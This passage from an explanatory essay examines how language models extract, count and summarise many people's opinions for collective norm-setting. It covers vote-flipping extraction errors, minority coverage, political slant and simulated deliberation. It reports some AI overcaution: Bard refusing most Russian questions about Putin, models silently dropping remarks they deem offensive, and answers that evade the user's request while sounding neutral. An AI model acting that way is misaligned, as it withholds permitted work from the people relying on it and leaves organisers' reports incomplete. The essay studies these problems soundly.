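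Some of the Chinese targets were noun phrases and others were complete claims, which were harder for every model. GPT-5.6 scored 78 out of 100 on noun phrases and 71 on claims, on a measure that weights the three labels equally. A proposed norm such as "the system should refuse to discuss doses" is a claim, so the lower score is probably the better guide for groups that write norms.

GPT-5.6 and Claude rarely confused support with opposition. GPT-5.6 made this error in 35 of the Chinese conversations (1.4%) and Claude in 101 (3.9%), while three cheaper models in the same test made it in 11% to 18%. The other 620 of GPT-5.6's 655 errors involved the neutral label. Some of these may be reasonable disagreements, because "neutral" covers both ambiguous texts and texts that express no view.

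A model can change the result of a vote by misreading some supporters as neutral, even if it never reverses anyone's view. Suppose 1,000 people write about a norm, 520 in favour and 480 against. The opponents write bluntly, and the model reads all of them correctly. Many supporters add conditions, and the model records 52 of the 520 supporters as neutral. It has read 94.8% of the people correctly, but the extracted ballots show 468 in favour and 480 against. A program that counts these ballots correctly will report that the norm failed.

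If the model also records 10% of the opponents as neutral, its accuracy falls to 90%, but the result is correct because supporters win 468 to 432. In general, if *s* people support a norm and a smaller number *o* oppose it, and the model reads shares *e*ₛ and *e*ₒ of these groups as neutral, the result flips when *s*(1 − *e*ₛ) < *o*(1 − *e*ₒ). With 520 supporters, 480 opponents and no errors among the opponents, misreading 7.7% of the supporters as neutral ties the vote.

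An organiser therefore cannot tell from overall accuracy whether the winner is safe from the model's errors. She needs the error rate for each side of her own question. She cannot get it from Li and colleagues' counts, which pool many targets and lump together supporters the model read as neutral and neutral people it read as supporters. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for cases where a model predicts votes that people never cast. In its illustration, 75% of the predicted votes are right, yet a proposal's approval falls from 80% to 40%.

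A written opinion may not contain a full ranking. A person who writes only about why she wants full answers has put norm C first but has not said whether she prefers A or B. Plurality needs only her first choice. The Borda count also needs her preference between A and B, and if the model fills that in, part of her ballot is a guess. An organiser who collects prose may therefore have reason to choose a rule that works with incomplete ballots, or to ask people directly about the options they did not mention.

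### Reading and counting in one prompt

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, tested models on reading and counting many texts in a single prompt. For the synthetic half of the benchmark, they joined short texts such as app reviews, news items and text messages into one long input. They asked how often each label applied, sometimes only for particular users or dates. The prompt did not include the texts' labels, so the model had to work them out. The researchers chose easy labelling tasks and removed texts that two weaker models both mislabelled.

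Scores fell as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). At 50 tokens per text, that is from about 150 texts to about 2,400. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 91 to 62 points out of 100, and GPT-5 from 86 to 46. These scores include partial credit for slightly wrong counts.

To find out whether the models' errors came from reading or counting, the researchers reran the questions with the correct labels printed next to the texts. The scores of the four models they retested rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding and counting the relevant items. Opinions about norms are harder to label than spam, so labeling errors would probably matter more in a consultation, but the counting problem would remain.

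Some of the failures were easy to notice. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, often calling the task impossible, and Gemini 3 Pro reached its output limit before answering 45% of them. GPT-5's failures are more worrying for an organiser because a wrong total looks like a right one. It attempted 83% of the questions and answered 44.5% of those correctly. Stronger models have appeared since, but *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) still describes the synthetic tasks as a benchmark that frontier models have not saturated.

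### Leaving the counting to code

Arguably, a model should not count votes at all. It can extract the ballots and leave an ordinary program to apply the rule. A program adds 6,000 ratings as reliably as ten, and instant runoff takes a few lines of code.

Research on long inputs supports this division of labour. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) cites tests of a recursive language model, a system that stores the input outside the prompt, writes code to process it and can call a model on selected pieces. On the Oolong benchmark, the system raised the score of Qwen3-Coder-480B from 36% to 48% and that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 0% to 24%. These gains are large, but both models still scored below 50%.

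*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) compared this kind of system with one that could write code but could not call a model on pieces of the text. Code alone worked well where a program could solve the whole task, such as following links in a graph. It struggled on Oolong, because no simple program can tell what a text means. Having model calls label short pieces and code combine the labels worked better. After training on inputs of 32,000 tokens, the system could use the same method on inputs eight times as long. For a consultation, this suggests extracting each person's ballot in a separate call, so that the model never has to track hundreds of people at once.

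With this arrangement, the organiser can publish the ballots without names, and anyone can recount them or apply another rule to see whether the winner changes. Participants can look up their own ballots. If a model wrote the counting program, others can read it and test it on a set of ballots with a known result, such as those of the nine people in the health example.

But the program counts whatever the model extracted, even if it is wrong. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions* (Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the extraction step. Five local models and GPT-5.2 labelled 474 reviews of four London restaurants, using five labels from very negative to very positive. Each model labelled every review ten times, and code averaged the results. The reviewers' own star ratings, which the models were not given,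 served as a comparison.

Reviewers' star ratings ranked The Ivy first, but GPT-5.2 and four of the five local models ranked J. Sheekey first. This is not necessarily an error, because The Ivy led by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 4, and stars rate the whole visit, while a label describes the text of the review. All the models also gave lower ratings on average than the reviewers did, but this could change the winner only if the reduction differed between restaurants.

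Repeating the extraction does not resolve such a close contest. When the researchers resampled the model's repeated answers, each local model kept its winner in 86% to 100% of cases. When they resampled the reviewers instead, it did so in 47% to 71%. With so few reviewers, a restaurant would have needed a lead of roughly 0.25 to 0.42 points to be reliably separated from another, and the largest lead was 0.13. A model can return the same winner almost every time even when the opinions do not support a clear winner. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues recommend publishing the margin and a list of the options that could plausibly be best.

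The counting program also contains choices that affect the result. In London, all four restaurants had averages closest to "positive", so a program that rounded the final averages to the nearest label would report a four-way tie. The 474 reviews came from 132 people, and averaging over reviews gives more influence to someone who reviewed the same restaurant several times. Averaging each person's reviews first removes this advantage. Anyone who reads the code can see these choices, but the organiser still has to make them.

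The extraction errors are harder to see, and the people who wrote the opinions are best placed to correct them. In the example with 520 supporters and 480 opponents, the model recorded 52 people as neutral and the norm lost by 12 votes. The organiser could restore the true result by asking those 52 people what they meant, which would take far less work than asking all 1,000 again. She would also need to check a random sample of the other ballots, because asking only the people recorded as neutral would miss anyone whose view the model had reversed.

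## Are minority views lost when a model summarises many opinions?

Even when code counts the ballots, organisers usually also want a summary of what people think and why. This summary is another aggregation rule, because its few sentences reflect some opinions more fully than others. An opinion's weight is how fully the summary reflects it, so an omitted opinion has a weight of zero.

Readers cannot see how much weight a model gives each view, and a summary can leave out the views of a tenth of the participants without containing a false sentence. *ARC* (2025) found that models summarising long documents left out important information more often than they misstated it. Checking a summary for factual errors would therefore miss the more common problem.

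### Measuring an opinion's weight

The most direct way to check whether a summary loses minority views is to ask participants how well it reflects their own. This is expensive, and the answers can also depend on whether participants agree with what the summary says. Someone who dislikes the majority's position may give a low rating to a summary that reports both sides accurately.

Researchers can instead train a model on such ratings and use it to score new summaries. The model costs little to run, but it learns the raters' habits and may do badly on topics outside its training data.

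Texts can be compared automatically, without ratings. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) uses a model that estimates whether a passage in someone's text implies a sentence in the summary. An opinion's coverage is its average score across the summary's sentences. This measure is unreliable for vague summaries because nearly every opinion implies a vague sentence. If a summary says only that tariffs affect the economy, supporters and opponents get almost the same coverage, although the summary includes neither side's view.

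### DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) combined human ratings with a trained judge. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about policy, technology and social life. Five models wrote 750 summaries of subsets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question and then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary represented it. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was and whether policymakers should use it, and compared it with a second summary.

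The researchers used these annotations to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which reads a question, an opinion and a summary and predicts the four scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Its rank correlation with people's judgements was about 0.48 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation), compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model tested. On representativeness alone, DeliberationJudge's correlation fell from 0.47 on the ten original questions to 0.20 on two new ones, so an organiser could not rely on it for a new topic.

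The judge then scored summaries by 18 models. Average scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger sets. But the judge compared each summary with the opinions that went into it, so a level score means that the average opinion is represented about as well in a summary of 300 opinions as in a summary of 100. Rare opinions could still be represented less well in the larger sets, because common opinions dominate the average.

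#### Two kinds of minority

To study minorities separately, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariff policy would have a positive or negative impact, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. Participants who said they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country formed the self-described minority. Every model represented this minority less well than the other participants, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

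The researchers also used an algorithm to find statistically unusual opinions, those far in meaning from their nearest neighbours. On tariffs, it searched separately among people with positive, negative and neutral views, so it could find people who held a common position for a rare reason. One such participant welcomed tariffs because they restarted conversations about race. The average gap for unusual opinions was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Across all ten original questions, it was about 0.036 and ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 between models.

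When the researchers split the opinions into random groups of the same sizes, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so chance and unequal group sizes do not explain the result.

The people who felt isolated and the people who made unusual arguments were mostly different people. Those who belonged to both groups made up less than a tenth of those who belonged to either. Two groups drawn at random, each a tenth of the participants, would overlap by about 5% on this measure. Some people felt isolated but wrote something quite common, such as that it was too early to judge the tariffs, while others made an unusual argument without thinking of themselves as a minority. A method that preserves rare arguments may therefore do little for people who feel unheard.

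#### Could the judge have caused the gap?

The 1,000 participants did not rate the summaries, so all the gaps come from the judge's predictions. Random errors largely cancel out over so many opinions, but a systematic error would not. If the judge gives low scores to unusual or hesitant opinions whatever the summary contains, its scores will show a gap even for a summary that includes them. The random split cannot detect this error, because both groups contain similar shares of unusual opinions.

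The training data make such an error plausible. The raters judged summaries of other people's opinions, so someone with a rare view may have given a low rating because nobody in the summarised group shared it. The judge could have learned to predict low scores for rare views in general. The gap for unusual opinions may also come from the judge because it hardly differs between 18 models of very different ability, although all of them may share the same tendency to favour common views. Asking the people whose opinions were summarised to rate the summaries would distinguish between these explanations.

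### Does fairness tuning or counting first help?

Other research finds unequal coverage without relying on this judge. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi tested three small models on product reviews, grouped by sentiment, and on tweets, grouped by ideology or stance. For each summary, they measured how far each group's average coverage was from the overall average. The mean deviation was about 5.1 for all three models, on a scale where zero means equal coverage. When they first averaged each group's deviations over all the summaries, the figure fell to between 1.3 and 1.6. Most of the inequality therefore favoured different groups in different summaries and cancelled out across the collection, but it would not cancel out for an organiser who publishes only one summary.

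The researchers then trained the models to prefer the more equal summaries among several. The consistent bias fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the deviation in single summaries fell only to between 4.0 and 4.5. A prompt aimed at fairness reduced this deviation less, and for one model, Gemma 2, a grading model rated the resulting text much less relevant.

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) used a different standard in *REFER*, that a summary should reflect each side in proportion to its share of the input. They gave models sets of 30 political tweets or eight reviews, split evenly or 75 to 25 between two sides. With an ordinary prompt, 55% of GPT-4o's summaries were unfair by this standard. Telling the model to count the opinions on each side first did not help (57%). Telling GPT-4o-mini to count first and think step by step lowered its rate from 55% to 51%, but telling the smaller Llama 3.1 8B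 only to count first raised its rate from 57% to 62%. These models are old, but newer ones also miscount long inputs, and a model that miscounts the opinions has the wrong proportions to match in its summary.

In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) separated combining the reviews from writing the summary. One model extracted each film critic's verdict on aspects such as plot and pacing. A program then searched for the combined set of verdicts with the smallest total distance from the individual reviews, and a second model put the result into prose. A grading model scored how clearly the summaries showed disagreement, from 1 to 10. Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.2 when it had to combine the reviews itself and 6.4 when it received the combined verdicts. GPT-5 scored higher on its own (6.7) than in a version with combined verdicts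 (5.4).

Moving the aggregation into a program makes the rule visible but does not make it favour minorities. Suppose each critic gives a positive or negative verdict on each aspect, and the program chooses the set of verdicts with the smallest total distance from the critics' own. That set contains the majority's verdict on every aspect. A critic who liked the plot when most did not has no influence on the merged verdict unless the program also reports the size of the split.

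### When models replace the participants

Disagreement can also disappear before anyone writes a summary, if models stand in for the people. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared 100 human discussion groups with simulated versions of them. The human groups had worked on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated group had one agent per participant, which started with the answer that participant had given before the discussion. The agents then discussed the puzzle, and Shao recorded how often everyone in a group ended with the same answer.

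Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51.1% reached full consensus. The simulated groups did so in 85.2% of cases with DeepSeek V4 Flash in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode, which is 34 and 44 percentage points higher. The gaps were almost the same in a comparison of 98 groups that used only submitted answers. Shao chose both comparisons after seeing the data. The planned comparison of all 100 groups gave larger gaps of 62 and 72 points, but it counted the last recorded answers of people who never took part in the chat, which makes human consensus look rarer.

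Consensus was also a poor sign of a right answer. When Shao replaced the cards' letters and numbers with neutral words, 98.7% of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Little of this carries over directly to summarising. A summariser reads a fixed set of texts, and no participant changes her mind while it works. In chat mode, hiding the agents' messages from one another cut consensus from 87% to 31%, so most of the agreement depended on agents reading each other's messages, which does not happen in summarising. Questions about norms also lack the single correct answer that a logic puzzle has. In a small replay of five student groups discussing AI in hiring, Shao found the opposite error, as agents changed their opinions less readily than the students did.

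The result does mean that organisers who simulate a deliberation instead of holding one cannot treat the agents' agreement as evidence that people would agree. Simulated opinions can be too uniform even before any discussion. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that the answers of agents with assigned demographic profiles were often much more concentrated than those in a human survey. *DOCKET* (2026) found a similar narrowing when models wrote comments on proposed American regulations. Procedural points made up 60% of the models' claims but 16% of the human ones, and claims from personal experience almost disappeared.

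### What weight should a minority view have?

A gap in coverage is a fault only if the smaller group should have had more weight. Suppose 100 people comment on how an AI system should answer questions about medicine doses. Eighty want general information with a warning, because they worry about mistakes. Fifteen want full answers. The last five also want general information with a warning, but because a normal dose can harm people with kidney disease, which nobody else mentions.

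**Equal coverage of persons** means that the summary reflects each participant's view equally well. **Coverage of distinct arguments** means that every argument appears, however few people made it. **Coverage in proportion to support** means that each group gets space according to its size, so the three groups would get 16, 3 and 1 sentences in a 20-sentence summary.

A short summary might say that most people want general information with a warning and some want full answers. This partly covers the five people, because it includes their position, but it omits their argument about kidney disease. The summary may still be acceptable under proportional coverage, since their argument's share of a five-sentence summary would be a quarter of a sentence.

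Each standard has drawbacks. Covering every person equally encourages vague language. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a system where AI representatives write and rank statements for their users, notes that a statement close to everyone's views has to stay near what they already agree on. Giving both sides equal space avoids vagueness but can make a view held by 15 people look as popular as one held by 85.

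Checking which arguments a summary covers doesn't measure how much support each one has, and someone must decide when two arguments are distinct. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a rule for shops that accept food benefits. The models identified support or opposition correctly in 93% to 96% of a human-labelled sample, but the average number of themes each model found ranged from 137 to 237. Some of the extra themes may be different names for the same idea, but a model that found fewer themes may also have merged arguments that the commenters would consider distinct.

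Proportional coverage can round small groups down to nothing, and it rewards campaigns that send many copies of the same letter. A version of it can apply to arguments instead of people. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) compares the ratio of arguments for and against a proposal in a debate with the ratio in its summary. The paper also proposes a looser check of whether the balance still favours the same side. A summary can pass this check even if it drops the losing side's only argument.

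The measured gaps violate different standards:

| Measured gap | Equal coverage of persons | Distinct arguments | Proportion to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-described minorities, 0.02 to 0.08 | Violated | Not shown, since many made common arguments | Not shown, since a smaller group is due less space |
| Unusual opinions, 0.03 to 0.04 | Violated | Probably violated | Not shown, since a rare argument is due very little space |
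| Unequal coverage by sentiment, ideology or stance, about 5.1 | Violated | Not tested | Not tested |
| Summaries that misstate the balance of tweets or reviews, about 55% | Not tested | Not tested | Violated |

The first two rows assume that the judge's scores are right. The judge's 0-to-1 scale covers eight points of the original ratings, because it also had to fit the comparisons between summaries. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale, 0.036 is less than a third, and 0.02 is about a sixth. The best and worst of the 18 models differ by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 in representativeness, so on tariffs, holding a minority view could lower a participant's score about as much as replacing the best model with the worst.

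These averages do not suggest that models routinely omit minority views. But an average gap of 0.036 could mean a slight loss for everyone with an unusual opinion, or a loss of nearly three rating points for one in ten of them and none for the rest. In the second case, some arguments would probably be missing from the summary. When a group writes norms, a missing argument can matter more than a misjudged share of support. If the kidney argument is correct, it is a reason to change the norm even though only five people made it. American law partly reflects this, since agencies must answer significant public comments, according to *DOCKET*.

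No single summary is likely to meet all three standards. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* found no best method even for the simpler task of picking a few existing opinions, because methods traded off representation, consensus and diversity. An organiser can avoid part of the conflict by publishing both a count of support, produced by code, and a list of distinct arguments with links to the original comments. Readers can then see that five people raised kidney disease and read their reason.

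Proportional coverage is easy to check once the statements have topic labels. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) examined a ten-statement summary selected by an older, non-generative algorithm. Infrastructure and transit made up 21% of the original statements, so a proportional summary would have included about two on that topic. This one included none, but it had five on urban planning and environment, which made up 16% of the originals.

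## Do a model's own political leanings enter the collective statement?

A summary can under-represent a view because few people hold it, but also because of the view's politics, even if half the participants hold it. Political bias in summaries is a common worry because many chatbots give left-of-centre answers to political questions. But a model's own answers and its summaries need separate tests, because a model whose own answers are slanted may still summarise other people's views accurately, just as a civil servant who votes for one party can still take accurate minutes.

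### The mirror test

The neutrality requirement for voting rules also applies to text. If a model aggregates opinions neutrally, replacing each opinion with its mirror image (the equivalent view from the other side, argued equally well) should produce the mirror image of the original collective statement. In symbols, *F*(*m*(*P*)) = *m*(*F*(*P*)), where *m* swaps the sides and *F* turns a set of opinions *P* into a statement. If the model samples its words at random, the condition applies to the distribution of its statements over many runs.

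Suppose readers score statements from −1 (entirely left) to 1 (entirely right). In the original set, 60 of 100 people are on the right, and the statement scores 0.1. In the mirrored set, 60 are on the left, and it scores −0.3. Half the sum of the two scores, −0.1, is the slant the model adds. Half the difference, 0.2, is how far the opinions move the statement. Without the added slant, the scores would have been 0.2 and −0.2. Someone who saw only the first statement would notice a slight tilt to the right and have no reason to suspect that the model had added a slant to the left.

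Real opinions rarely have exact mirror images. If someone opposes a tariff because it raised the price of her car parts, the mirrored claim that it lowered the price may be false. A model that leaves out the false claim fails the test for a nonpolitical reason. Researchers can avoid rewriting opinions by varying how many come from each side, with 60 real opinions from the left and 40 from the right in one set and the reverse in the other. They can also keep a text and swap only the names in it. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Zhou and Tan in which models summarised otherwise identical texts differently after the researchers replaced one politician's name with another's.

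The scoring can also be biased. If the readers, or a model that replaces them, place the centre 0.1 too far to the right, every statement scores 0.1 too low, and the measured slant is off by the same amount.

There seems to be no published mirror test of collective statements. The closest evidence comes from studies in which researchers had several models summarize the same news and parliamentary debates, then measured the slant of the summaries.

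### Models' answers to political questions

Many more studies measure the leanings themselves. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers to American survey questions with those of 60 demographic groups and found left-leaning tendencies in some models trained on human feedback. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, and most tests placed most of the chatbots left of centre.

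Later studies also found that models lean left. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites one study that placed 96.3% of models in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass Test, and another in which models had more than 75% agreement with left-wing parties on the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. But the results depend on how researchers ask. Translating Wahl-O-Mat questions from German into English moved a model's position by 3.5 points. The paper's own comparison found models progressive on abstract principles and centrist on concrete policy decisions. A questionnaire about principles may therefore be a poor guide to a model's own choices on a specific norm, and it is an even weaker guide to how the model reports other people's choices.

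AI companies publish their own evaluations. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gave six models pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checked whether both requests in a pair received equally deep, engaged and well-reasoned answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

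A Claude model did the grading, and Anthropic had GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. So a model's score can depend on whether the grader counts a polite evasion as fair treatment.

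OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and found that strongly charged liberal prompts made answers less objective than strongly charged conservative ones did.

Each company tested its own products, and each had a reason to want a good result. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic published its scores while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". Anthropic released its method as open source, so outsiders can repeat the test on newer models, but its own check with another grader is not an independent replication. Neither evaluation tests how a model combines many people's opinions.

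### Does a model have one set of values?

A single score for a model's leaning assumes that its choices come from one stable set of preferences. The September 2026 paper *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested this assumption on seven open-weight models in four tasks. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. In each task, they compared every pair among 50 items, with four wordings of the question and both orders of presentation.

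If the choices come from one ranking plus random noise, then when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. GPT-OSS 20B broke this rule. It sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, such violations were too large for noise to explain, and they remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time.

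A mixture of rankings often predicted a model's choices better than a single ranking did. Each mixture could contain up to five rankings, each responsible for a share of the choices. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. It also took several rankings to describe human choices. One, which protected children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of those choices, and another, which protected doctors and executives, accounted for 26%.

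Several rankings can reflect gaps in a model's knowledge as well as mixed values. OLMo 3 7B needed almost five rankings for the populations of American cities, a purely factual matter. The paper also has no independent evidence that the rankings correspond to anything inside the model.

Even so, "the model's values" is often a misleading phrase. A model could appear centrist on average because it favours the left in half of its runs and the right in the other half. An organiser who publishes one statement would then get a result that leans one way. A mirror test should therefore repeat each request many times and report the spread as well as the average. For Gemma 4 on the car dilemmas, however, one ranking was enough.

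### Which side's points are kept

A model's political leaning could affect a collective statement by changing which points the model includes. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) studied this in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, using 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in the European Parliament. Five models wrote 2,000 summaries. Another model read each summary and reconstructed what each speaker contributed. The researchers then measured how closely each reconstruction matched the speech. Human annotators judged 96% of a sample of these reconstructions accurate.

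After adjusting for when each person spoke, the researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented speakers from left-of-centre parties more fully than others. Phi-4 did the same when it summarised each speech separately before combining them. When Phi-4 and Gemma 3 received a whole debate at once, they left out so many speakers that the researchers could not detect differences between parties. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not remove the bias.

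The left had an advantage because the models included more of what its speakers said in the summary. The models did not noticeably misstate the other parties' speeches.

This is the most relevant evidence of a partisan slant in summaries of many people's views, but the speeches on each side differed in more than their politics. Left-of-centre speakers may have made more specific proposals, which are easier to summarise. Language could also contribute, because Cunningham and colleagues found that models represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, and the comparison of parties adjusts for speaking order but not for language. A party with many English speakers would benefit from this whatever its politics. They counter these explanations by citing a 2024 study in which much older models (GPT-2, BART and T5) also favoured left-of-centre positions when summarising opinions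 from social media.

### Which words describe each side, and where the middle lies

A statement can include every point and still favour one side by calling it "concerned residents" and the other "opponents of change". Huang, Maab and Yamagishi looked for a similar bias in news summaries. They had 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families summarise sets of articles about the same event from left, centre and right outlets. They then compared how the summaries and the articles portrayed the two people or organisations that appeared most often, using sentiment as the measure. They tried four prompts designed to reduce bias, and they had a larger model pick the fairest of several summaries. Neither approach reliably corrected the sentiment.

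They also had a classifier label each sentence of a summary as left, centre or right. The models under-represented the centre, but the small Qwen models leaned left while the Gemma models leaned right. The classifier was trained on news articles, so it may misjudge single sentences in the flat style of a summary, which could explain some of the shortage of centre sentences.

Asking a model for "correct" wording may not keep loaded language out of a collective statement. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) tested nine models on gendered language. For pronouns, requests for correct or otherwise good language produced wording closest to what the models wrote for conservatives, while the results for job titles and similar nouns were mixed. These models are old, but the finding suggests that a model's word choices may not lean the same way as its answers to a questionnaire.

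Telling a model to be neutral may not keep its political leanings out of the collective statement if models place the middle differently. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT models write neutral summaries of the same 1,018 political reports from centre-leaning outlets, then measured how similar each summary was to left-leaning and right-leaning coverage of the same event. The differences between models were small but far too consistent to be chance. The paper's test statistic implies that the choice of model explains roughly 6% of the variation between summaries of the same report, and part of that could come from length or vocabulary instead of politics.

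The centre of national politics may also differ from the centre of the group. If 80 of 100 participants are on one side, a model that writes towards the national centre misreports the group's views. The model would still pass the mirror test if it pulled left-leaning and right-leaning groups inwards equally. In the earlier example, this pull would be visible in half the difference between the two scores, which would shrink towards zero.

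### What a model softens or refuses

Summaries also tend to tone down what people wrote. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested the summary functions of Microsoft Edge, Google Chrome and Perplexity Comet in February and March 2026. Each browser summarised the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets. GPT-5.2 then labelled the stance of every article and summary towards each party. For each stance, the table gives the percentage of articles whose summaries were more neutral.

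| Stance in the article | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Republicans | 53 | 40 | 31 |
| Favourable to Democrats | 37 | 38 | 30 |
| Critical of Democrats | 37 | 33 | 30 |
| Critical of Republicans | 24 | 24 | 20 |

On average across the three browsers, summaries softened 41.2% of the articles that favoured Republicans and 22.6% of those that criticised them. This contrast exaggerates the slant because it compares praise with criticism. When praise for Republicans is compared with praise for Democrats, Edge has a gap of 16 percentage points, while Chrome and Comet have almost none. However, all three browsers' summaries softened criticism of Democrats more often than criticism of Republicans, by 9 to 13 points.

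In the 20 articles that Xia and colleagues read, criticism of Republicans was usually the main subject, whereas criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in articles that praised Republicans. Summaries drop side themes, so this may well account for much of the gap in criticism. In the full data, 27% of the articles critical of Democrats also favoured Republicans, but only 14% of those critical of Republicans also favoured Democrats. This does not explain Edge's gap in praise, since the other two browsers summarised the same articles and showed no such gap. Edge also introduced 6.6% of its summaries of articles favouring Republicans as "neutral", compared with 1.9% for articles favouring Democrats, which suggests that it treated the two kinds of article differently.

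The direction of the slant changed with the topic. Of the summaries of neutral articles on gender and diversity, 14% leaned left and 3% leaned right. On Israel and the Middle East, 45% of left-leaning articles had summaries that were closer to neutral, compared with 33% of right-leaning articles. A group would therefore learn little about the slant on its own question from an average over all topics.

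The source of a text may also affect how it is summarised. Among neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones. Among those from left-leaning outlets, 6% received left-leaning summaries and almost none received right-leaning ones. Either the articles contained a slant that GPT-5.2 had missed, or the outlet's name influenced the browsers' summaries. Summarising the same article under a different outlet's name would settle this. For an organiser, the risk is that a participant who mentions her party gets a summary of what its members usually think instead of her own view.

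Softening can change the balance between two parties even when it treats them alike. The browsers toned down 56.1% of the articles that expressed anger. If one side of a dispute is much angrier, its submissions lose more of their force. The model would still pass the mirror test, because it would soften the other side's submissions just as much if the positions were reversed.

In the extreme case, a model refuses to repeat a view at all. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* mentions that Bard, Google's former chatbot, refused 90% of Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin. An organiser would notice if a model refused the whole task, but probably not if it wrote the statement and silently left out three remarks that it treated as offensive. Studies of refused questions do not measure how often such omissions happen.

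### How a model predicts support

Some systems choose between drafts by predicting what participants would think of them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains how the Habermas Machine does this. One model drafts a set of candidate statements, for example 32. A second model reads each participant's written opinion and predicts how much that person would agree with each candidate. The system converts the predictions into a ranking for each person, combines the rankings, and returns the winning statement. The paper calls this a simulated election.

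When someone writes only two lines, the second model has little information about her and guesses her preferences mostly from patterns in its training. Suppose 100 people face two candidates. Sixty write in detail, and the model correctly predicts that 28 prefer the first candidate and 32 the second. The other 40 write one line each and are evenly split. If the model assigns 26 of them to the first candidate and 14 to the second, the first wins by 54 to 46, although 52 people prefer the second. A political leaning in the model could cause one-sided errors like these.

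Evidence from Brazil shows that models can predict individual views when they have more information. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), volunteers compared pairs of policies from a set of 67 drawn from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, the main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Six language models trained on some of these choices then predicted others, generally more accurately than a rule that assumes everyone prefers the proposals of the candidate on their own side. Adding the predictions to a sample of real answers also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted.

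So a model need not reduce people to their party. But Gudiño-Rosero had people's earlier choices and details such as age and political orientation, which provide far more information than two lines of prose. As with ballots extracted from prose, an organiser needs to know the error rate for each side. She could measure it by asking some of the people who wrote little to rank the candidates themselves.

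### Would different training or several models help?

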